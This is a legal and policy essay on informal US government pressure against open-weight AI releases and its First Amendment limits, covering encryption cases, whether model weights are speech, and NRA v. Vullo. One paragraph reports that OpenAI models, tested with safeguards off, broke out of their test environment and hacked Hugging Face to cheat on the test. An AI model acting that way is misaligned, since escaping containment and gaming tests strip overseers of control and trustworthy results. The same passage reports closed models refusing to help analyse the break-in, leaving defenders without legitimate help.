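# Informal US government pressure on open-weight AI releases and its First Amendment limits

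## Why Washington would use informal pressure, and the law that applies

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. No US statute lets the federal government forbid an American developer from publishing a model's weights. Officials who want a release delayed or dropped can still ask, bargain, buy, fund and threaten. Jawboning is the usual word for such informal pressure on a private party to change what it says, publishes or carries. The First Amendment, which protects speech and the press against government, limits jawboning. Courts worked out those limits in cases about booksellers, insurers and social media companies, and how they apply to model weights is unsettled.

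### What publishing the weights does

A language model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture that describes how to combine them. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that these two parts make up the entire working model, so a person who has both can run it without the developer's help, though they may need better hardware. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised machines while others fit on a personal device. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) compares the weights to dials. Users can adjust them by training the model further on their own data, which changes how it behaves.

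Most people use AI models through a company's servers. They send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back, and the weights never leave the company's machines. The company can watch for abuse, tighten its safeguards, cut off a customer or switch the model off entirely. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They stayed down worldwide for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

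Nobody could do that to a model whose weights others have already downloaded. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights spread around the world in minutes.

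Officials can keep an open-weight model out of circulation only by reaching the developer before it publishes the weights. After publication, they can pressure hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which store and distribute weights, but a takedown there doesn't delete copies people have already made. They can also punish the developer, which may change its next release but doesn't withdraw the model it has already published.

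### Reasons to hold a release back, and reasons to want more of them

The obvious worry is misuse, because anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals of dangerous requests. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites research from May 2026 showing that this is quick and easy. The risk depends on what the model can do once the refusals are gone. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. That comparison used Chinese models from mid-April. Uren judges that Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI announced in July, is a significant advance on them, so the gap may have shrunk since.

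One incident that month supports both sides of the argument about cyber capability. OpenAI was testing models with their safeguards turned off when the models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Uren expects open-weight models to manage attacks of this kind before long. But when Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because it involved giving them real attack code. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

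In biology, the balance may favour attackers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that a capable enough model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against one takes years at best. He disputes the open letter's claim that broad access helps defenders, but he also opposes a ban on open weights. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with the results deciding the question. Testing before deciding seems right, but no federal law requires such tests.

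A second motive for restraint involves China. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes, so an American developer that acts alone in withholding its weights removes little from the world's supply. Restraint would do more if both countries practised it. Amodei similarly thinks testing must be global to work, and so needs Beijing's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation is possible, at least on biological weapons, because China has its own interest in preventing them.

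So far the two governments have agreed on smaller things, none of which limits what anyone may publish. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settled on a channel for AI-related incidents at their September 2026 summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release at the November meeting in Shenzhen, though Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side explained how that would work.

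There are signs that China might accept limits of its own. Uren reported in July that Beijing was weighing export restrictions on open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Xi's July speech praising open source also demanded "security and controllability", and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. In December the Chinese lab DeepSeek published conditions for its future releases, including restrictions on opening weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The US and China could therefore conceivably agree to mutual restraint. An American president who made that agreement would be promising restraint by private companies, and because no statute lets him order it, he would have to obtain it by informal means.

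Competition with China also gives Washington a reason not to discourage open releases. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that Chinese labs are now the global default for open weights. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In one small example recounted by Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the June directive to Anthropic and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders.

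An administration that thinks this way wants American developers to publish more. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said in August 2025 that the United States should export open-weight models, not ban them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Trump adviser David Sacks also objects that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that entrench the largest closed-model companies. When the administration considered acting against open models in July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, the options included sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Sanctions on a foreign lab are a formal power and raise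 different issues from a request to an American company to keep its weights private.

### The levers

The US government has little formal power over the release of an American open-weight model. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, creates a voluntary review of advanced models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory license or preclearance for publishing or releasing a model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only proposed bills would require testing before release.

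Export law also gives the government little authority over open-weight releases. Its rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Even under that rule, the department reasoned that the benefits of letting developers publish open weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*).

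That leaves the informal levers, meaning ways to influence a release without a law or order that forbids it.

- Persuasion. Officials can argue, publicly or in a private call, that a release would do harm, and they may know things the developer does not. Executive Order 14409 sets up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and provides for sharing results with developers.
- Voluntary commitments. A company can promise to test a model or to wait before releasing it. The order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities cross a set threshold, before other trusted partners receive it.
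- Funding and compute. An agency that hands out grants or time on government computers can attach conditions. The industry letter asks Washington for more computing power for startups and researchers, who would feel such conditions most.
- Procurement. The government is a large customer and can favour or drop a supplier. TechTarget questioned whether the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that bid for federal contracts.
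- Pressure on hosts. Officials can go to the service that distributes the weights and leave the developer alone. A host has less at stake in any single model and will probably give way sooner.
- Requests backed by formal powers. A request weighs more when the official making it also controls export licenses, sanctions or investigations. In July 2026 Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist, were "on the table" for Chinese AI companies.

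Most of the 2026 evidence on how AI companies respond to these levers is about closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The June directive concerned two of them. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, and by July it was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. The review framework that followed in August exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

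These episodes are decent evidence of how much pressure officials will apply and how readily a company gives in. They are poor evidence about open weights in one respect, because access to a hosted model can be changed after release. A company that limits access can widen it the next month, and officials who regret a release can ask the company to withdraw the model. A developer can't recall published weights, even if officials ask it to, so officials have more reason to press hard before release.

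### Three questions for every case

A legal challenge to this kind of pressure can succeed only if the First Amendment protects the publication, the pressure was coercive, and someone has the right to sue.

The first legal question is whether the First Amendment protects model weights at all, since it covers speech and whether a file of numbers counts as speech is disputed. If weights are speech, a law requiring a license to publish them would be presumed unconstitutional as a prior restraint, which is a government bar on speech before publication. An informal request does not bar publication, because the developer may refuse. Informal pressure is attractive to officials partly because it can produce the same result as a license requirement without creating a statute that a court could strike down.

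Coercion matters because the First Amendment binds the government, not companies. If Meta keeps a model private for its own commercial reasons, or Hugging Face deletes a model it dislikes, nobody's First Amendment rights are at stake. Officials are also free to voice their opinions. Eugene Volokh (2025), a law professor who reviewed the case law for a Senate committee, describes a New York City official who wrote to department stores in 1980 urging them not to stock a board game that mocked people on welfare. A federal appeals court found no violation because the letter contained no threat. Volokh adds that the official had no enforcement power over the stores. In 1991 another appeals court reached the same result about a federal commission that had written to companies such as 7-Eleven over the sale of pornographic magazines. The judges reasoned that officials may criticise even what they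 have no power to regulate.

Volokh also imagines national security officials who tell a newspaper that a story will get people killed and ask it to delay publication. He thinks the request is probably lawful, and the paper may welcome the information. An official who shows a developer alarming test results and asks it to delay releasing a model's weights for a month does much the same thing.

A request from a powerful official can sound like an order. Official conduct is legally coercive if, in context, it reasonably conveys a threat of adverse government action for not complying. The Supreme Court applied that idea in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which Volokh was one of the NRA's lawyers. He draws an analogy to labour law, where courts recognise that employees hear hints in an employer's words that a less dependent listener would miss. A developer that needs federal contracts or export licenses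 hears similar hints in an official's request.

Another legal argument against informal pressure is weaker and less settled. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) the Supreme Court said that "significant encouragement" can make a private choice legally the government's, even without a threat. Volokh suggests that a standing programme of requests might count as significant encouragement where a single phone call would not, though he accepts that courts may be reluctant to make that distinction. If he is right, a regular system of voluntary reviews would be more open to legal challenge than an occasional request.

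A challenge in federal court also needs a plaintiff with standing, meaning one who can show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) lost for lack of standing. A case is even harder to bring when the weights were never released. The developer has the clearest injury but is often the least willing to sue, because the government is also its customer and regulator. A researcher or startup that wanted the model would have to prove that officials kept the developer from releasing it, and the developer can always say that it changed its own mind.

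## The 1990s encryption cases and whether publishing weights is speech

The closest precedents for a legal dispute over publishing weights come from the 1990s, when the US government required a license to put encryption software on the internet. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, and officials feared that foreign governments and terrorists would use it to hide from American intelligence. Two academics sued for the right to publish their code, and in both cases a federal appeals court held that source code was speech. Neither case reached the Supreme Court, and how far the reasoning extends to weights is disputed.

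### Two professors and the export rules

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and two C programs, and later in English instructions. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish them. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license for the paper, the code and the instructions. The department dropped its claim over the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

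President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, but publishing code online still required a license. Posting code counted as exporting it if foreigners could reach the site. The same code needed a license on a floppy disk but not in a printed book. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a denial in court.

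Bernstein won before a district judge in 1997 and again, by two votes to one, before a panel of the Ninth Circuit in May 1999. The panel reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that a computer can't run it until a compiler has translated it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Cryptographers had testified that source code lets them state their ideas more precisely than English does. The judges compared this to how mathematicians use equations.

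The government replied that it was concerned only with what the software did. The majority rejected this argument because it would let "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" remove the protection of anything expressive. The judges noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to require a license to speak.

The majority decided that the code was expression, so it treated the license requirement as a prior restraint. A licensing scheme for speech must set a short, fixed time for decisions and provide prompt court review, and the export rules did neither. The standard that officials applied was also so vague that it hardly limited them. The judges drew a very narrow exception from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case for publication that would directly and immediately endanger national security, but the government didn't argue that publishing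 Snuffle would do so.

The judges cited a 1996 National Research Council report on software vendors, who had explained that they had good reason to keep their complaints about the export licensing process to themselves. This evidence bears directly on informal pressure because the vendors depended on the export officials for licenses, so no official needed to ask them to stay quiet.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to teach and discuss ideas, but he thought most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt things with it, not read it. He would have treated exporting the code as conduct and let Bernstein challenge the export rules only as they applied to him. His description of the typical user also fits people who download model weights fairly well.

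Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In July 1997, the Commerce Department told him that its controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license, but he would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. A district judge ruled against him, reasoning that the function of source code overshadows its expression.

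In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed that ruling. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most of the public can't read but which musicians use to communicate. They said courts should consider what the code does only when deciding whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict the speech. They pointed to intermediate scrutiny, the test for rules that burden speech while aiming at something else, but did not apply it themselves.

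Neither case produced a Supreme Court ruling, in large part because the government retreated. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew the earlier opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The Commerce Department then amended its encryption rules, and the Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the district court to consider the amended rules. The government settled with Bernstein before the larger panel could rule and let him post his code, according to Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

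The Bernstein opinion therefore binds no court, including those in California, where the case arose and many AI developers are based. Junger's holding on source code binds federal trial courts in the Sixth Circuit. Judges elsewhere have often followed the reasoning without ruling for the programmer. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), as Rozenshtein notes, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decoding copy-protected DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

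### From source code to weights

Civil liberties groups invoked these cases when the Commerce Department studied open weights in 2024. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the department that it might have to tailor any policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. CDT and Mozilla also led a joint letter, which said that courts may find that export controls on publishing weights "implicate the First Amendment". The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) asserted more bluntly that the First Amendment constrains the government's ability to limit the publication and use of open models.

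The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, made the argument again in 2026 after the export directive to Anthropic. It argues that limiting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as limiting encryption did, though it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules. EFF's comparison with the 1990s fits an open-weight developer better than Anthropic, whose models were closed, because an open-weight developer, like Bernstein, wants to put a file on the internet for anyone to download.

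Model weights are much harder for people to read than source code. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and a trained programmer could follow it. At a thousand numbers to the page, a model with ten billion weights would fill ten million pages, and nobody could learn much by reading them. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the reasoning in *Bernstein* therefore doesn't extend to weights. People use source code to explain things to each other, but they use weights mainly to make a machine do something.

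Rozenshtein also criticizes the slogan "code is speech". He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who noted that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it to someone. If that made padlocks speech, everything would be speech. Rozenshtein's test is whether code's expressive function outweighs its practical function, and he thinks weights clearly fail it. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct.

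Rozenshtein is probably right about the result, but his test is hard to reconcile with *Junger*. The district judge in that case also weighed expression against function and found that function outweighed it, and the Sixth Circuit reversed him for doing so. A court that follows *Junger* would first ask only whether weights express anything to anyone, and would consider their uses later. The developer would still have to show that weights express something, and both appeals courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code.

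Weights might instead count as scientific information. CDT notes that open models let outsiders study the released components in depth, and a researcher who publishes weights alongside a paper lets others check the work. Rozenshtein concedes that a seismograph's raw output is as unreadable as weights, and that the First Amendment may protect scientific data, but he replies that people chiefly use weights to run the model. That seems a good answer for a large commercial model, but it is less convincing for a small one that a university releases for others to study, which is close to what Bernstein was doing.

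Another objection to protection is that no person wrote the weights, because a training program set them through an enormous number of small adjustments. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, finds the human authorship in the company's choices about training data, objectives and guardrails. He compares these with the editorial choices of social media companies, which the Supreme Court treated as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). This argument works better for closed models, because a company that runs its own model controls the model's output, while anyone who downloads open weights can train the guardrails away.

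Barthold also argues that the First Amendment protects the right to receive information, whatever its source, so people may be entitled to a model's answers even if the model has no rights of its own. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not itself speech, and that limits on weights might violate users' rights if they stopped people from using models. But he adds that most people use models through the cloud and never need the weights.

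That reply overlooks that, for some users, the weights are the only way to get the information. When Hugging Face was broken into in July 2026, the company turned to an open-weight model only after closed ones had refused to help. The readers' argument seems the most promising one for protecting weights, and it doesn't depend on people being able to read the numbers, though courts would have to accept that a model's output is speech.

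### Mark's divided answer

Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, considers separately whether the First Amendment protects each part of an AI model. Mark thinks it probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with one another. He thinks weights are probably unprotected, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, supervised the project, and the institute describes it as a starting point for future work.

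He relies partly on comparing weights to object code, which he believes the Ninth Circuit refused to protect. That misreads the opinion. The judges wrote in a footnote that they were expressing no view on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had submitted evidence about its expressive uses in cryptography. Even if weights are just like object code, *Bernstein* leaves their status open.

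Although Mark thinks weights probably aren't speech, he classes a license requirement for open release as an administrative prior restraint, which is a restraint on speech. Such a scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Mark wants people drafting laws to assume strong protection, so that a licensing law would survive if a court disagreed with him about weights. He also thinks a scheme might escape those requirements if a court found its safety tests content-neutral, meaning that they don't depend on the message expressed.

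An informal request lacks the safeguards he listed, because an official who calls a developer does not have to publish a standard, meet a deadline or offer an appeal.

### What courts decided in 2025 and 2026

No American court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech. The nearest decision concerned outputs and came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the federal judge agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case then settled, leaving the question unresolved (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

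The free-speech group FIRE had urged an immediate appeal, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that if output is unprotected, the government will have almost limitless power over what AI systems may tell people. EFF and CDT also filed a brief in the case, in which EFF stressed that a chatbot's words can reflect choices by its makers and users. If a higher court adopts that view, the readers' argument for weights becomes much stronger, although Trevino and Nikolich would still distinguish the outputs from the machinery that produces them.

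A case about gun files bears more closely on whether weights are speech. Defense Distributed publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make an untraceable plastic pistol. New Jersey's attorney general sent it a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, and the state then made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains. The company challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

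The judges accepted that computer code can be protected speech. They ruled against the company because its complaint lacked enough facts to show that its files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). The decision therefore leaves open whether other gun files could be speech. But it moves the argument about function to the start of a case, rather than the end as in *Junger*. Under this approach, a developer suing over weights would have to explain in its complaint what the weights communicate and to whom. Many developers would struggle to do that, and might lose before the government had to justify anything.

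The Third Circuit refused in April 2026 to rehear the case. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only with additional signs of expressiveness. If the Court held that communicative code is covered without more, a developer would still have to show that weights communicate, but not that they are expressive in some additional way.

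### What intermediate scrutiny would ask

Suppose a court did treat weights as speech, and an agency had barred publishing any model that scored above some level on tests of its ability to help with biological weapons. If the judges saw the rule as aimed at what the model can do, they would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than that interest requires. The Sixth Circuit added in *Junger* that the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation must relieve them directly and materially.

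Preventing a pandemic is important enough, but showing that the harm is real would take evidence about the model in question, preferably from tests with its refusals trained away. The judges in *Junger* recognised that national security can outweigh free speech, but found that the record did not settle whether it did in that case. Mark thinks courts would accept some uncertainty. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that either group in the case was planning an imminent attack on the United States.

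The government could have the most trouble showing that a restriction would reduce the harm. If a Chinese lab has already published equally capable weights, keeping an American model private does little to stop an attacker. EFF makes a related complaint about the June 2026 directive, which restricted Anthropic's models but not rivals' models with similar cyber capabilities. The government could more easily defend a rule limited to models more dangerous than anything already available, or a delay of a few weeks while companies patch the flaws that a model can find.

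Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues for the toughest standard, strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark accepts that a court might apply this standard if a safety test looks for particular text, such as instructions for making a weapon, because the rule would then depend on content. The Ninth Circuit did not decide the question in *Bernstein* because the licensing scheme failed either way.

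### If weights are not speech

The First Amendment's rule against coercion protects speech from official threats. If the law treats publishing weights like handing out padlocks, and not as speech, an official who threatens to investigate a developer unless it keeps the weights private has not suppressed any speech. Whether the official made a suggestion or a threat would then not matter to a First Amendment claim about the weights. The developer might still argue separately that the official exceeded the powers Congress gave.

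A developer's opinions are speech, whether or not its weights are. If officials punish a company for criticising them, it can bring a retaliation claim, even if the punishment has nothing to do with publication. EFF supported such a claim in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. An open-weight developer could bring one if, say, it testified against a licensing bill and then lost a federal grant. It would have to prove that it lost the grant because of its testimony, which is difficult when officials can point to a real security concern about the model.

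The First Amendment also protects much of what a developer publishes alongside its weights. A release often includes a technical paper and source code, and the State Department's retreat over Bernstein's paper suggests that a license requirement for papers is hard to defend. Some companies also publish a constitution for their models, which Lawfare describes as both a statement of the company's values and a means of controlling the model. An official who threatened a developer into withdrawing a paper or rewriting its stated values would face a serious First Amendment claim. But the developer could win that claim, publish the documents, and still be unable to publish the weights.

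Rozenshtein allows one more exception, for a developer that publishes weights as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply to the publishing, as it did to the burning of draft cards in the 1960s. But the Supreme Court upheld a protester's conviction for burning his draft card, so the comparison isn't encouraging for developers.

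## NRA v. Vullo: when persuasion becomes coercion

Even if weights are speech, a developer that gives in to an official's request will usually have to show coercion to win a First Amendment claim. The Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), about paperback books in Rhode Island, and *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), about gun owners' insurance in New York.

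### The Rhode Island book notices

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its members reviewed books and magazines and voted on which were "objectionable" for readers under 18. They could recommend prosecutions but had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone. Instead, they wrote to distributors. Four publishers sued over the letters, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963).

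Max Silverstein & Sons, the publishers' exclusive wholesaler in most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices, one of which listed the novel *Peyton Place*. The commission thanked Silverstein in advance for his "cooperation" and told him that police chiefs had the list too. The first notice included the sentence "The Attorney General will act for us in case of non-compliance." A police officer usually visited soon after a notice arrived to ask what he had done about it. Silverstein stopped filling orders, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. He testified that he did this to avoid a court case.

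The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. The justices agreed that he would have broken no law by refusing. But they found that he had not complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly disregard an official's veiled threat to prosecute them.

The justices also objected that the commission had bypassed the courts. A prosecutor who wants to stop the sale of a book must prove at trial that it is obscene. The commission got books off the shelves without proving anything, and it gave publishers no prior hearing and no appeal. Rhode Island's attorney general conceded that several of the listed publications weren't obscene. Adults also lost access to the listed publications, although the commission was supposed to protect children. The Court concluded that the notices amounted to a system of prior restraint.

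The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so Rhode Island could have banned some of the listed publications outright. Its scheme still failed because the commission had no reliable way to separate them from protected ones. The same argument would help AI developers who release weights. Even if the government could lawfully restrict the most dangerous models, an official who used threats to stop a release would not have proved that the model was one of them.

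### New York and the NRA's insurers

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and can investigate them or refer them for prosecution. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered insurance to its members. Lockton administered the policies, Chubb and Lloyd's of London underwrote them, and the NRA took a share of the premiums. The full opinion (FindLaw, 2024) bases its account of what happened next on the NRA's complaint, which the courts had to accept as true at that stage of the case and which no trial ever tested.

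In October 2017 Vullo began investigating an NRA insurance policy called Carry Guard, after a tip originally from a gun-control group. Her department found that the policy illegally covered intentional criminal acts and that the NRA had promoted it without an insurance license. On February 14, 2018, while the investigation continued, a gunman murdered 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

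Vullo met privately with Lloyd's executives on February 27. According to the complaint, she told them she wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA. She then raised technical violations in the insurance market unrelated to the NRA, and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to cut back its NRA business.

In April she sent guidance letters encouraging the insurers and banks she regulated to review their ties to the NRA and manage any "reputational risks". In a press release with Governor Andrew Cuomo the same day, she urged companies to join those that had already broken with the group.

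Lockton and Chubb signed consent orders, which are settlements with a regulator, in early May, and Lloyd's signed one in December. Lockton paid $7 million, Chubb $1.3 million and Lloyd's $5 million. The companies admitted that they had broken insurance law and promised not to offer any NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones. The promise not to offer lawful programmes is hard to explain as a remedy for illegal insurance.

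### What the justices decided

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the NRA's lawsuit in 2022. It considered the guidance letters ordinary government speech and the Lloyd's meeting ordinary enforcement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticise a group forcefully and try to persuade others to follow their lead, but may not use the power of the state to punish or suppress its speech.

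The NRA therefore had a valid claim if Vullo's conduct, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" aimed at its speech. Lower courts had used four factors to identify such threats, and the justices accepted them as a helpful but incomplete guide.

- Wording and tone. Vullo wrote her guidance letters politely, which had impressed the appeals court. The justices read the letters together with what she had allegedly said at Lloyd's.
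- Regulatory authority. Vullo could investigate any insurer doing business in New York. Sotomayor observed that people react differently to a stern letter from a federal prosecutor than to one from an out-of-state school board.
- Whether the recipient perceived a threat. Minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting recorded that the gun issue had become a regulatory and legal matter.
- Whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Vullo had offered to overlook violations. The Supreme Court held that such an inducement can be as coercive as a threat, since "comply and I'll look the other way" puts the same pressure on a company as "comply or I'll prosecute".

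No single factor settles a case, and officials can coerce even companies they don't regulate. Volokh describes a letter from the Staten Island borough president to a billboard company about a church's anti-gay billboard. The borough president had no direct control over billboards, but he mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" the company earned in his borough and asked it to contact his lawyer. An appeals court held in 2003 that a jury could find an implicit threat in the letter.

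Vullo pointed out in her defense that the NRA's insurance policies were illegal and that selling insurance isn't speech, but neither argument worked. She could enforce insurance law, but not to silence a group she disliked.

Two justices wrote separate opinions. Neil Gorsuch warned lower courts against using the four factors as a checklist. He thought the appeals court had gone wrong partly because it examined each allegation separately instead of considering what the allegations conveyed together.

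Ketanji Brown Jackson's opinion matters more for AI developers. She wrote that coercion does not by itself violate the First Amendment, because governments routinely use coercion to enforce ordinary laws. A plaintiff must also show how the coercion suppressed or punished speech. That is easy to show when officials threaten a bookseller over a book, but it was harder in this case because the targets were insurers. Jackson thought the NRA's complaint might work better as a retaliation claim.

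If weights are speech, a developer pressured to withhold them would easily satisfy Jackson's extra step. If they are not, its only claim would be retaliation for something else it had said. *Vullo* shows that such a claim can be valid even when the activity officials block, such as selling insurance, is not itself speech.

### Why the NRA still lost

The Supreme Court left the lower court one issue, whether Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had "clearly established". In *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit accepted that the NRA had described a First Amendment violation but ordered the dismissal of its remaining claims.

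The judges reasoned that earlier cases had involved threats against a speaker, or against someone who carried the speaker's message, such as a book distributor. Vullo had pressured insurers, who carried no message for the NRA, and no case before 2018 had clearly forbidden that. The judges added that their own court had misjudged the First Amendment question in 2022, so they could hardly expect a regulator to have got it right four years earlier.

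The NRA asked the Supreme Court to review the case again, and the justices declined on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. They gave no reasons and noted no dissents, the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case* reports. The refusal effectively ended the lawsuit.

According to Reason (2025), the appeals court accepted that Vullo's alleged conduct was a violation but found that she had too little warning that it was. The Cato Institute's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* objects that officials can escape liability for obvious violations whenever no earlier case has nearly identical facts. The criticism is fair, though the 2024 decision would make it hard for a regulator who did the same thing today to claim that the law was unclear.

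An official who pressures an AI developer directly is in a different position from Vullo, because the developer is the alleged speaker. The closest precedent is *Zieper v. Metzinger* (2007), which the Second Circuit discussed in its 2025 opinion. Law enforcement officials feared that a dystopian film would start a riot after a filmmaker posted it online. They phoned him repeatedly and sent FBI agents and police officers to his home over his lawyers' objections. The court held that a jury could reasonably find coercion, but it granted the officials immunity because their conduct fell well short of the threats in *Bantam Books*.

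A developer seeking damages would probably do no better than the filmmaker. Officials could argue that it had no clearly established right to publish weights, because their First Amendment status is unsettled. Suing federal officials is harder still. The NRA sued under Section 1983, which covers people acting under state law, and Congress has passed no general equivalent for federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officials for damages over First Amendment retaliation without such a statute.

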